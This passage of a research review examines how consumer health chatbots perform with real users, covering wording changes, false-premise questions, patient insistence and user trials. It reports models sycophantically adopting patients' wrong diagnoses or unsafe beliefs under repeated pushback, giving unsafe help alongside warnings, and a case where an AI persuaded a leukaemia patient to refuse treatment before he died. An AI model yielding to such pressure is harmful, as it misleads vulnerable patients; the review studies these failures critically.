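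These results call for caution, partly because the models tested (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model) are now old. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, both wrote the anxious and dramatic versions and read the answers, so it may have introduced some of the changes itself. Overall accuracy on these cases also stayed about the same. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models were brittle, but don't claim that a given change in style will reliably push the advice in one direction.

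Doctors also react to style, but apparently less than models do. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed. Summarising the case, however, shifted the clinicians' decisions but not the models'.

Newer models seem to cope better with informal wording. In the Australian experiment, rewriting the vignettes in a patient's voice changed the share of correct answers by less than three percentage points in either answer format, although the scores for emergencies are hard to interpret.

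Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, found no effect of plain language. They gave clinical trial abstracts to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether a treatment worked. The questions came in pairs, one phrased positively ("Does X work for Y?") and one negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). A separate model judged whether the two answers had the same conclusion.

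The models reached the same conclusion for the positive and negative versions of a question 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they answered the same positive version twice. The change in wording made a real difference of about four percentage points, but most of the inconsistency was there without it. The gap widened to almost eight points over four messages in which the user grew more and more convinced.

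Using technical or plain terms in the question made no significant difference to any of these results, probably partly because the models received the same trial abstracts each time. An assistant that has to search for its own evidence might find different studies for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma".

### Questions that assume something false

Zhao and Yang (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* that everyday language and false beliefs are separate problems. A patient can describe symptoms accurately in informal language, or ask a well-written question about a disease they wrongly believe they have.

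*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 585 questions that assumed a myth about cancer was true, such as that nobody treats advanced lymphoma. The team generated the questions with language models and kept the ones that a model failed to correct. No model fully corrected the myth in more than 30% of them. Because of how the questions were chosen, this result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, though it shows that they are easy to find.

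*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. GPT-5 sorted 33,090 posts to find replies in which the clinician corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked, and physicians checked samples of its work. This left 1,103 questions, about 3% of the posts.

The researchers tested five models on 100 of these questions and measured whether each reply corrected any false assumption and whether it still gave the patient what they had asked for. GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88% of its replies but gave the unsafe or misguided help in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

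In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin stubbed her toe. It turned red, and she asked how best to remove what she thought was a splinter. Foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes, and the physicians wanted her to go to an emergency department. GPT-5 warned her about infection and told her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it safely.

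Telling the models in advance which assumptions were false helped only partly. Claude Opus 4.5 still answered the original question 33% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 60% of the time. Failing to detect the false assumptions therefore explains only some of the errors. The models also seem to tend to answer the question as asked.

Sambara and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it contained both the warning and the instructions. That is strict, but they have a point, because physicians looked at ten GPT-5 replies that did correct an assumption and found that the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three of them. Daniel stopped reading at the word migraine, and the woman with the red toe might skip to the numbered steps. Testing whether she would requires readers, and the study didn't include any.

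The test also doesn't check whether models "correct" patients who were right, so an assistant that doubted everybody would do well on it.

### When the user insists

Users can also argue with the assistant after it answers. According to *Testing the Black Box* (2026), consumer health chatbots often give stable answers to factual questions, but this stability can mislead testers because sycophancy may appear only after a user has pushed back or played down a symptom several times.

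Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, measured this for diagnosis. They rewrote 1,391 exam questions and published case reports in the first person and asked nine models for the five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. It added no new symptoms, so the models had no medical reason to agree.

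On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, the average was 32.1%, but the rates for the two commercial models were lower, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. People get these two models in the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Some patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, accepted the invented disease half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

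Counting only the times a model accepts the patient's diagnosis misses the times it switches to a different one. When the patient suggested a close but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Patients who expressed doubt without suggesting a disease led the models to change their diagnosis more often than most of the patients who did suggest one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since many of the case reports are difficult and the first answer was often wrong, but a patient's doubt is poor evidence about which disease they have.

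Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, report much worse results for safety advice. They wrote 600 scripts of five messages each. In the first message, the user states an unsafe belief. In the next three, the user defends it with personal experience, friends' opinions, and articles or videos, and in the last, the user demands that the model agree. Across 20 mostly open models, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the fifth. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate, 21.9% over all five turns. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate across all models but did not solve the problem.

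The scripts continued regardless of what the model said, and the judge, another language model, marked a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with warnings. Both choices probably raise the number of replies marked unsafe.

Most conversations in the HealthChat-11K logs ended after one message, and only about 2% contained any disagreement or negative emotion from the user. If people still behave like that, the 5.9% is much closer to ordinary use than the 75.7%. However, the few who do argue may be the people a wrong answer could harm most. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI had convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors whose study the AI had cited told his son that the AI was wrong. By the time he changed his mind, it was too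 late to save him.

### Missing details and other languages

Most experiments on wording preserve the medical facts, so they can't show what happens when the user leaves some out. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) removed details from exam questions. GPT-4o held up fairly well but was easily swayed by confidently stated opinions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when information was missing. Both models are old, and exam questions contain so much detail that a model can often do without some of it, which is less true of an 18-word message.

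Languages other than English are an even larger gap. More than half of the Copilot conversations weren't in English, but HealthChat-11K excludes all such conversations and the experiments above used English. *CLINIC* (2025) did test health answers in several languages, but on models from around the time of GPT-4o. Its test of altered questions measured how similar the new answer was to the original, so a model that was wrong both times could score well.

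### From a vignette to a message

The Mount Sinai asthma case, which the physicians had marked for the emergency department, shows how much can disappear.

Here is an invented message from the same patient, slightly longer than the HealthChat-11K average:

"asthma's been bad since this morning, inhaler helps a bit but it comes back. ok to just take it again before bed?"

| In the vignette | In the message | What happened |
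|---|---|---|
| Age 36 | – | Lost |
| Wheezing | "bad" | Blurred; could mean a cough or a tight chest |
| For twelve hours | "since this morning", "before bed" | Kept, if the model works it out |
| Four uses of the inhaler | "take it again" | Number lost |
| Partial relief | "helps a bit but it comes back" | Kept |
| Speaks in full sentences | – | Lost; typing doesn't show it |
| Slightly raised carbon dioxide (in one version) | – | Lost; the patient couldn't measure it at home |
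| – | "ok to just take it again" | Added: a leading question and a plan to stay at home |

The patient has turned a question about urgency into one about an inhaler, which matters more than the changes to spelling and capitalization. A model can answer the inhaler question correctly without mentioning the hospital. The Australian rewrites wouldn't have tested this.

The rewrite also makes the test harder to mark. The physicians chose the emergency department after reading the full case, but a doctor who saw only the message would probably want to know how many times the patient had used the inhaler and whether they could finish a sentence. If the tester keeps the original gold standard, a model can score well by sending everyone with a returning wheeze to hospital. A new gold standard for the message would have to accept a follow-up question as correct, at least when the model also explains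 which symptoms need immediate care.

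## Experiments in which members of the public work through medical scenarios

Chat logs don't show what was wrong with the users, so nobody can judge whether they made the right decisions. User tests with vignettes avoid this problem by using cases that doctors have already assessed. Participants imagine being the patient and write their own messages, so they can forget to mention details, such as how often they used an inhaler, as a real patient might.

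### The Oxford experiment

For the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose participants so that each group resembled the country's adult population.

The ten scenarios describe everyday situations. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* mentions a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. The underlying conditions range from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

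The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model, without knowing which one. GPT-4o was the model the public was most likely to use at the time, Llama 3 is an open model that other developers can build on, and Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. These participants had to send at least one message and could send as many as they liked. The fourth group, the control, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

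The researchers asked everyone the same two questions. Participants first chose the healthcare service they needed from the five dispositions. They then had to explain their choice by naming every medical condition that had affected it. The second answer was correct if it included at least one condition from a list of relevant ones, drawn up by four doctors who hadn't seen the intended answers. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, and the researchers stopped when every group had given 600 responses.

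Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios and both questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario. This let them compare a model-alone test with a user test on the same cases.

### What the participants decided

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
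| Participants using any of the three | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | no significant difference from the assistant users |

The control group did better than the assistant users at naming conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that over 40% of the control group were right. Bean and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a third of the assistant users were right, their odds were 0.5. The control group's odds were then 1.76 times that, or 0.88, which means about 47% of them were right. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions.

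Participants in all four groups were equally bad at choosing a disposition. They were right about 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With 600 responses in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in either direction.

The disposition matters more for safety, and the study didn't detect that the assistants helped or harmed people on this measure. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, told the University of Oxford that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The transcripts contain examples of this, but the experiment doesn't show that asking a language model is more dangerous than using a search engine.

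Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Those who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent levels of care than the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The marking could explain part of the gap in naming conditions, because one correct condition was enough and wrong ones weren't penalized. Assistant users named 1.33 conditions on average. If the control group wrote longer lists, as people might after reading a page of search results, some of its lead came from having more guesses. Spelling isn't the explanation, because the software that compared each answer with the doctors' list allowed for spelling mistakes. On 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

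The control group was also a demanding comparison, because its members could use the whole internet, including a national health website. The assistants might well have beaten people who had no help at all. But nearly everyone with a chatbot on their phone also has a search engine, so for British patients this is the comparison that matters. The result may not apply in countries without a trusted public website. The comparison would also be hard to repeat today, since many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results.

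The participants were all responding to made-up symptoms, not their own. Ethan Goh of Stanford University raises this objection in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. People may talk to a chatbot differently when the problem is made up. It is hard to say whether this makes the results better or worse. A participant earning £2.25 may write less than a frightened patient would, but has a clear list of symptoms to copy from and isn't using a phone while in pain. The control group also worked from made-up symptoms, so this can't easily explain why the assistant users did worse at naming conditions.

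### Where GPT-4o's advantage went

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in 65.7% when conversing with participants. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases.

When the model had to work from what people told it, its success rate at naming the condition fell 29 percentage points, from 94.7% to 65.7%, or about 69% of the original rate. The success rate for people's final answers was at least 31 points lower still, at 34.5% or less, which is at most 53% of the model's rate in the conversations.

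The figures show where in the conversation the right answer disappeared, but not why. They don't establish that the first loss came from what participants typed, or the second from how they read the replies.

In the model-alone test, the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the relevant conditions. A participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, and the model could answer well without naming a disease. The different questions may explain part of the 29-point difference. Part of it may also come from cases where the participant described everything and the model misinterpreted it.

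The second loss also has several possible causes. A participant may have missed the right suggestion, read it and rejected it, or accepted it but not written it down. Some participants also named a correct condition that the model had never mentioned. Their answers count towards the 34.5%, so people probably dropped more correct suggestions than the subtraction implies.

A model that mentions a relevant condition more often doesn't necessarily have users who name one more often. Command R+ named a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3, even though it was the weakest at naming conditions when tested without users. Yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error on the conversation figures are about six points, so the order of the models is uncertain.

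Suppose a better version of GPT-4o drew out every missing detail and named a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations. If people still named one only 53% as often as the model did, they would do so about 50% of the time, roughly the same rate as the control group.

People had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were on the list. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

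Daniel would have the same trouble with a reply that listed tension headache, migraine and a brain bleed, unless it explained how to tell them apart.

### Thirty conversations up close

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, picking one at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine.

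With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 70%. The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, but the 16 cases are incomplete first messages, and some of those participants later filled in the gaps.

One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, which would have pointed to gallstones. Calling this "user error" is harsh, because people who don't know what gallstones feel like can't know that the location matters. A doctor would have asked, and Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, said that chatbots should too.

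The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model's first reply was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. In two others, the model gave too much weight to one term that wasn't central to the case, which in one conversation was "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a British participant in the same conversation.

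The Star prints two messages about headaches that got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The first participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The second participant also had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light, but described the headache as the worst ever, said twice that it had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told that participant to go to the emergency room.

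Only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset, and a doctor would have been more alarmed by that message too. Bean and colleagues nonetheless present the messages as very similar, and Bean told The New York Times that "very small words make very big differences".

The doctor would still have worried about the first message, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and pain from light can mean meningitis, as GPT-4o said in its second reply. The doctor would also have asked how quickly the headache started. The two messages are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o missed a warning sign and failed to ask that question than that it reacts to meaningless changes in wording. It is also unclear how much of the difference was chance, because each message got only one reply. Sending each message 25 times, as the Australian team did with its asthma case, would separate the effect of the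 wording from the model's ordinary variation.

Participants used the assistants in very different ways. Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. Two seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later. Some participants noticed when a conversation was going wrong and redirected it, so users aren't always the source of the problem.

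### Exam scores as a guide to users' results

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the models' scores on exam questions would have predicted the participants' results. They took 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and scored each model on each condition. They compared GPT-4o's score on gallstone questions, for example, with the results of the people who had used GPT-4o for the gallstones scenario. With three models and ten scenarios, they had 30 comparisons for each of the two questions participants answered.

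The model's exam score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for dispositions in 26. In several pairs, the model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the participants gave the right answer.

A constant gap would be easy to live with, because a tester could subtract it. The bigger problem is that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. A high exam score on a topic told the researchers almost nothing about whether people would do well on it. (Replacing the participants with simulated users didn't help much, since those results were also a poor match for the real ones.)

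The comparison used very few exam questions on some topics. There were only ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage and six on tinnitus, where a single question moved the score by 17 percentage points. Noise like this hides correlations, so a larger set of questions might reveal a modest one. The study also tested only three models, which is too few to show whether models with better exam scores overall help their users more.

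The models were also unreliable at the triage that participants often asked them to help with. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong disposition between a third and half of the time. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested to The New York Times that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and have much less training in the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make from experience.

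### When researchers do the typing

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in Germany in March 2024, a few months before the Oxford experiment, in which participants did not have to type anything. Removing this step can help show what causes the losses.

Each of the 600 participants read a vignette and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a ready-made answer and chose again. Half saw the reply ChatGPT gave when it was sent the complete vignette and asked how urgent the case was. The other half saw the result from Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests. The vignettes were more realistic than most, because patients had written them while deciding whether to seek care.

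These are the shares of right decisions before and after participants saw the answer.

| Type of case | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT made no difference overall, even though it had all the details, so incomplete messages can't explain the result. Misreading the advice can't fully explain it either, because fewer people correctly decided to treat themselves at home after seeing ChatGPT's answer. Kopka's earlier review found that language models of that period advised nearly everyone with a trivial complaint to see a doctor, and some participants probably followed such advice.

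The improvement with ChatGPT in the emergency row wasn't statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 22 people, of whom 15 were right before and 20 after. A much larger trial might show that ChatGPT helps people recognise emergencies but makes them too anxious about minor problems.

Ada's result shows that people paid about half a euro to act out a scenario will still change their minds and make better decisions when the advice is good enough. Participants' inattention is therefore unlikely to be the only reason why language models didn't help in the Oxford study.

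However, Kopka and colleagues picked Ada because it was one of the best symptom checkers, and three team members entered the symptoms separately and used the majority result. An ordinary user might enter them differently and get worse advice. The trial also had no group that answered twice without any advice, so some of the improvement could have come from participants reconsidering their answers. The comparison between Ada and ChatGPT doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

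Of the participants who saw ChatGPT's answer, 83% kept their first decision, as did 73% of those who saw Ada's. Kopka and colleagues conclude that people often resisted wrong advice, but the counts behind this claim are inconsistent. They report that 38 of 52 people who were wrong at first switched after correct advice from ChatGPT, and give this as 57%, but it is 73%. They also report that 14 people dropped a right answer after wrong advice. That would mean 52 people changed their decision, but the paper reports that only 50 people in the whole ChatGPT group did.

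The two experiments also differ in which mistake people tended to make. The Oxford participants underestimated urgency, while most of the German participants with a self-care case wanted to see a doctor. National habits may play a part, but the choice of cases probably matters more. Participants can't overestimate the urgency of a case that needs an ambulance or underestimate that of one that needs only rest, so including more serious cases will make underestimation look more common, and including more mild ones will do the reverse.

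### What people said while they decided

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 other people, who typed the symptoms into ChatGPT or Ada themselves while describing their thoughts. Most had a university degree, and all were friends, relatives or more distant contacts of the interviewers. The interviews can therefore show why somebody might ignore or misuse advice, but not how common each reason is.

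Several people had made up their minds before they asked the assistant. Those who recognised the symptoms from their own experience trusted that experience and saw no need for an assistant. Daniel has had migraines before, so he might never ask one.

One participant was fairly sure the case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. The participant would still have ruled those out, but felt confused and considered the case more urgent. Another saw so many possible diagnoses that going to a doctor quickly seemed the only way to stop worrying.

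Mentioning a possible bleed at the top of the reply would help Daniel. Given these reactions, though, it might also frighten many people with tension headaches into going to hospital, unless the reply explained what makes a bleed likely.

Participants also cared about how specific the answer was. One dismissed ChatGPT's reply because it recommended an appointment if the symptoms were new or getting worse, even though the participant had already described them. Some liked that Ada gave a figure for each possible cause, such as 4 out of 100 people. ChatGPT gave no such figures, so a reader could mistake an unlikely cause for a likely one. Another participant trusted ChatGPT because it felt like talking to a real person.

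### Newer models

OpenAI told The New York Times, in the story that The Star reprinted, that GPT-4o is no longer in use and that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions would address one of the main problems in the transcripts, but six times a very low rate could still be low, and the figure comes from OpenAI's own data.

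The age of the models matters more for some of the Oxford results than for others. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time on its own, so more medical knowledge could improve that result very little. Its dispositions were right only 64.7% of the time, which left much more room for improvement. Newer models may also produce better questions and clearer answers, and either could reduce the accuracy lost in conversation with users. The Oxford percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for the assistants of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better.

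Experiments with medically trained people have had mixed results. In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, the physicians who left out good advice from GPT-5.4 had short conversations with it, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and those who sent more messages didn't do better. If they had added every recommendation the model made to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model.

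In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. The students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The rare disease may explain some of the difference from the Oxford results, because the Oxford scenarios mostly involved common conditions that a search engine handles well. Bean and colleagues say their results might not hold for rare conditions. Medical students also know which findings to type and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, which the Oxford participants struggled to do. The students were naming diseases, so the trial doesn't show whether a model would help anyone decide how urgently to get care.

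In a much larger trial, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China enrolled 6,360 adults, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The team also tested 33 physicians and four models on the same vignettes.

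This design combines the strengths of the other two by recording people's first guesses, as Kopka and colleagues did, and letting participants write their own messages, as in the Oxford study. It also compares the assistant with a search engine, and its 48 vignettes make the result less dependent on a few cases.

The trial ended on 1 July 2025, according to AI Analytics' entry of the same title. A search in December 2026 found no published results from the trial, and no experiment in which the public worked through scenarios with a model released in 2026. The search may have missed some studies, but it found no evidence that current assistants help or harm people in this kind of test.

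The team's exclusions may skew the Chinese results, which have yet to appear. The team accepted only people with a record of careful answers to online surveys, and excluded anyone who replied "don't know". It also excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with DeepSeek. If the longer limit removed more hasty participants from the DeepSeek group, that group would have an advantage that didn't come from the model. The rules also remove many of the hurried and confused people who are most likely to misuse an assistant.

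## Studies in which people bring their own health problems

Participants in the scenario experiments had a written list of symptoms and no reason to worry about them. People who ask about their own health must first notice their symptoms, which is the link in Daniel's chain that scenarios can't test. They also know things a scenario leaves out, such as what they have already tried and how their pain compares with last year's. And they care whether the answer is right.

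The drawback is that participants' decisions are hard to assess. No panel of doctors has determined what care each person needs, and a symptom such as an itchy torso may go away before anyone finds the cause. Instead, some researchers ask participants what they thought of the assistant or what a doctor later told them, and researchers who work in a clinic can check the medical records.

### Building an assistant that asks questions

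*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google with 163 people who each had a health question of their own. The first three studies consisted of 33 one-hour interviews between February and June 2025. Each interviewee tried two versions of a chatbot while a researcher asked what they expected from it and why they typed what they did.

The ten people in the first round wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One version of the chatbot answered immediately and then asked for details, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the version that asked questions first. One said it was more like talking to a doctor. Another was glad not to have to work out how much information to give. That difficulty probably explains many of the incomplete first messages in the Oxford transcripts.

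The second round went less well. Its 11 participants compared an ordinary Gemini model with a new version that gave a full answer and also asked questions. Six preferred the new version and three preferred the ordinary one, but only one of ten participants directly answered a question from the new version. The answers were long and the questions weren't always in the same place, so people skimmed past the questions or didn't think they needed to reply. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

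A marking scheme like HealthBench's could have given the second-round assistant full points for these questions, although almost nobody answered them.

In the third round, Sayres and colleagues always put the assistant's questions at the end and tried two screen layouts with 12 people. One layout had a single column with the answer above the questions, and the other had two columns, with the conversation and questions on the left and the assistant's best answer so far on the right. Six people preferred two columns and four preferred one. The team also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but some participants didn't notice the button, and everyone preferred to have the answer in view.

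The result was the Wayfinding AI, which the team built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by changing its prompts and training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of reply its developers want. They revised the assistant after each round of interviews, then kept it unchanged for the fourth study.

### The comparison with 130 people

The fourth study compared the Wayfinding AI, in its two-column layout, with unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants were American adults who weren't health professionals, and they could ask about anything except mental health. Each participant discussed one question with both assistants, in random order and for at least three minutes each, without knowing which was which. Most then chose to upload their conversations, 119 with the Wayfinding AI and 112 with unmodified Gemini.

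| | Wayfinding AI | Baseline AI |
|---|---|---|
| First reply asked a clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| First reply asked nothing | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average turns, all conversations | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| Average turns, questions about the cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Average turns, other questions | 3.43 | 4.44 |

(The difference in the last row could be due to chance.)

People mostly used their turns to answer the Wayfinding AI's questions, while with the baseline they more often asked for more detail, changed the subject or stopped.

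One of the published conversations begins with a question about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The Wayfinding AI replied with three questions, one of which covered medical conditions and medicines. The user answered only the first, giving a platelet count of 642,000, which is high. The assistant asked three more questions, and the user again answered one. The user didn't mention taking hydroxyurea until the fifth message. Hydroxyurea lowers the platelet count, so the user almost certainly already had a diagnosis. The user might never have mentioned the drug to the baseline, but would probably have mentioned it sooner to the Wayfinding AI if it had asked about medicines first or asked one question at a time.

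Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI on five of six measures: helpfulness, relevance of its questions, tailoring of its replies, understanding of their goals, and efficiency. There was no significant difference on the sixth, ease of use. When participants compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI on four of those five measures and had no clear preference on efficiency. They also had no clear preference about which assistant to use next time, which is surprising if one really was more helpful.

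The blinding was only partial because one assistant visibly had two columns. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout.

The bigger limitation is that all these results are participants' opinions. The study didn't score whether the answers were correct or whether anyone made a better decision, and the team had told participants not to treat the answers as advice or act on them. Daniel might give top marks to an assistant that asked him five thoughtful questions about migraine, even if its answer was wrong. It's still useful to know that people prefer assistants that ask for context, since people won't answer questions that annoy them, but this preference can't show that those assistants are safer.

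### Fourteen thousand Fitbit users

A later Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the questions also make the answers more accurate. It recruited Fitbit app users in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five chatbots. No clinician supervised the conversations.

The base chatbot, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was instructed only to stay on health topics and to list possible diagnoses, so the user led the conversation. Two others asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as where the symptom is, when it started and how bad it is. One followed a fixed list, and the other could adapt the list. The last two chose their own questions, using an approach based on the Wayfinding AI.

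At the end of the chat, Breda and colleagues asked participants what a healthcare provider had diagnosed. They asked those who hadn't yet seen a provider again two weeks later. They counted a chatbot as correct if the provider's diagnosis was among its top five suggestions.

All four interviewing chatbots did significantly better than the base one, with accuracy 27.57% higher on average. The two with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Developers may therefore be able to get most of the benefit with a list of questions from a medical textbook, rather than something as elaborate as the Wayfinding AI.

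This is the best evidence so far that context-seeking helps people with real symptoms, because the study assigned participants at random and measured accuracy instead of satisfaction. But only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. Those who had already seen a doctor could repeat the doctor's words to the chatbot, which makes the task easier. The base chatbot was also an old model, and newer ones may ask more questions without being told to.

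The top-five measure is also generous from a patient's point of view. If a chatbot listed a brain bleed fifth, after four kinds of ordinary headache, its answer to Daniel would count as correct even if he stopped reading after the second. The accuracy figures don't cover urgency either.

Breda and colleagues also found that SymptomAI's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, so the comparison covers only how well each interprets a transcript. It doesn't show that a patient would do better with the chatbot than with a doctor.

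### The Boston clinic study

Medical records are more reliable evidence than participants' memories. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's journal publication in October 2026.

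Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. Patients also had to be adults with a single complaint, have English as their main language and use a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those went to their appointment. Two had to drop out because they turned out during the chat to want to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, which patients in vignettes never do. One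 had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had one related to mental health.

A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing, out of the patient's sight, and had instructions to interrupt in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or somebody else;
- the chat was causing the patient significant distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
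- the patient asked to stop.

No physician had to stop a chat, although 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger.

Physicians did step in during some chats without stopping them. Brodeur and colleagues report three examples in their preprint. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

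The first two remarks matter more because they concern triage. In two of the 100 chats, a doctor thought AMIE should have asked a question or given a warning about emergencies. Both patients were probably fine, but someone using the same chatbot at home wouldn't have received the missing question or warning.

The absence of stops is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physician always spoke to the patient straight after the chat to clear up concerns and correct errors. A physician who noticed a worrying but not urgent mistake could wait a few minutes to correct it, so some problems that would matter at home were no reason to stop the chat. Patients also filled in their survey after this conversation, so some of the satisfaction they reported may have been with the physician.

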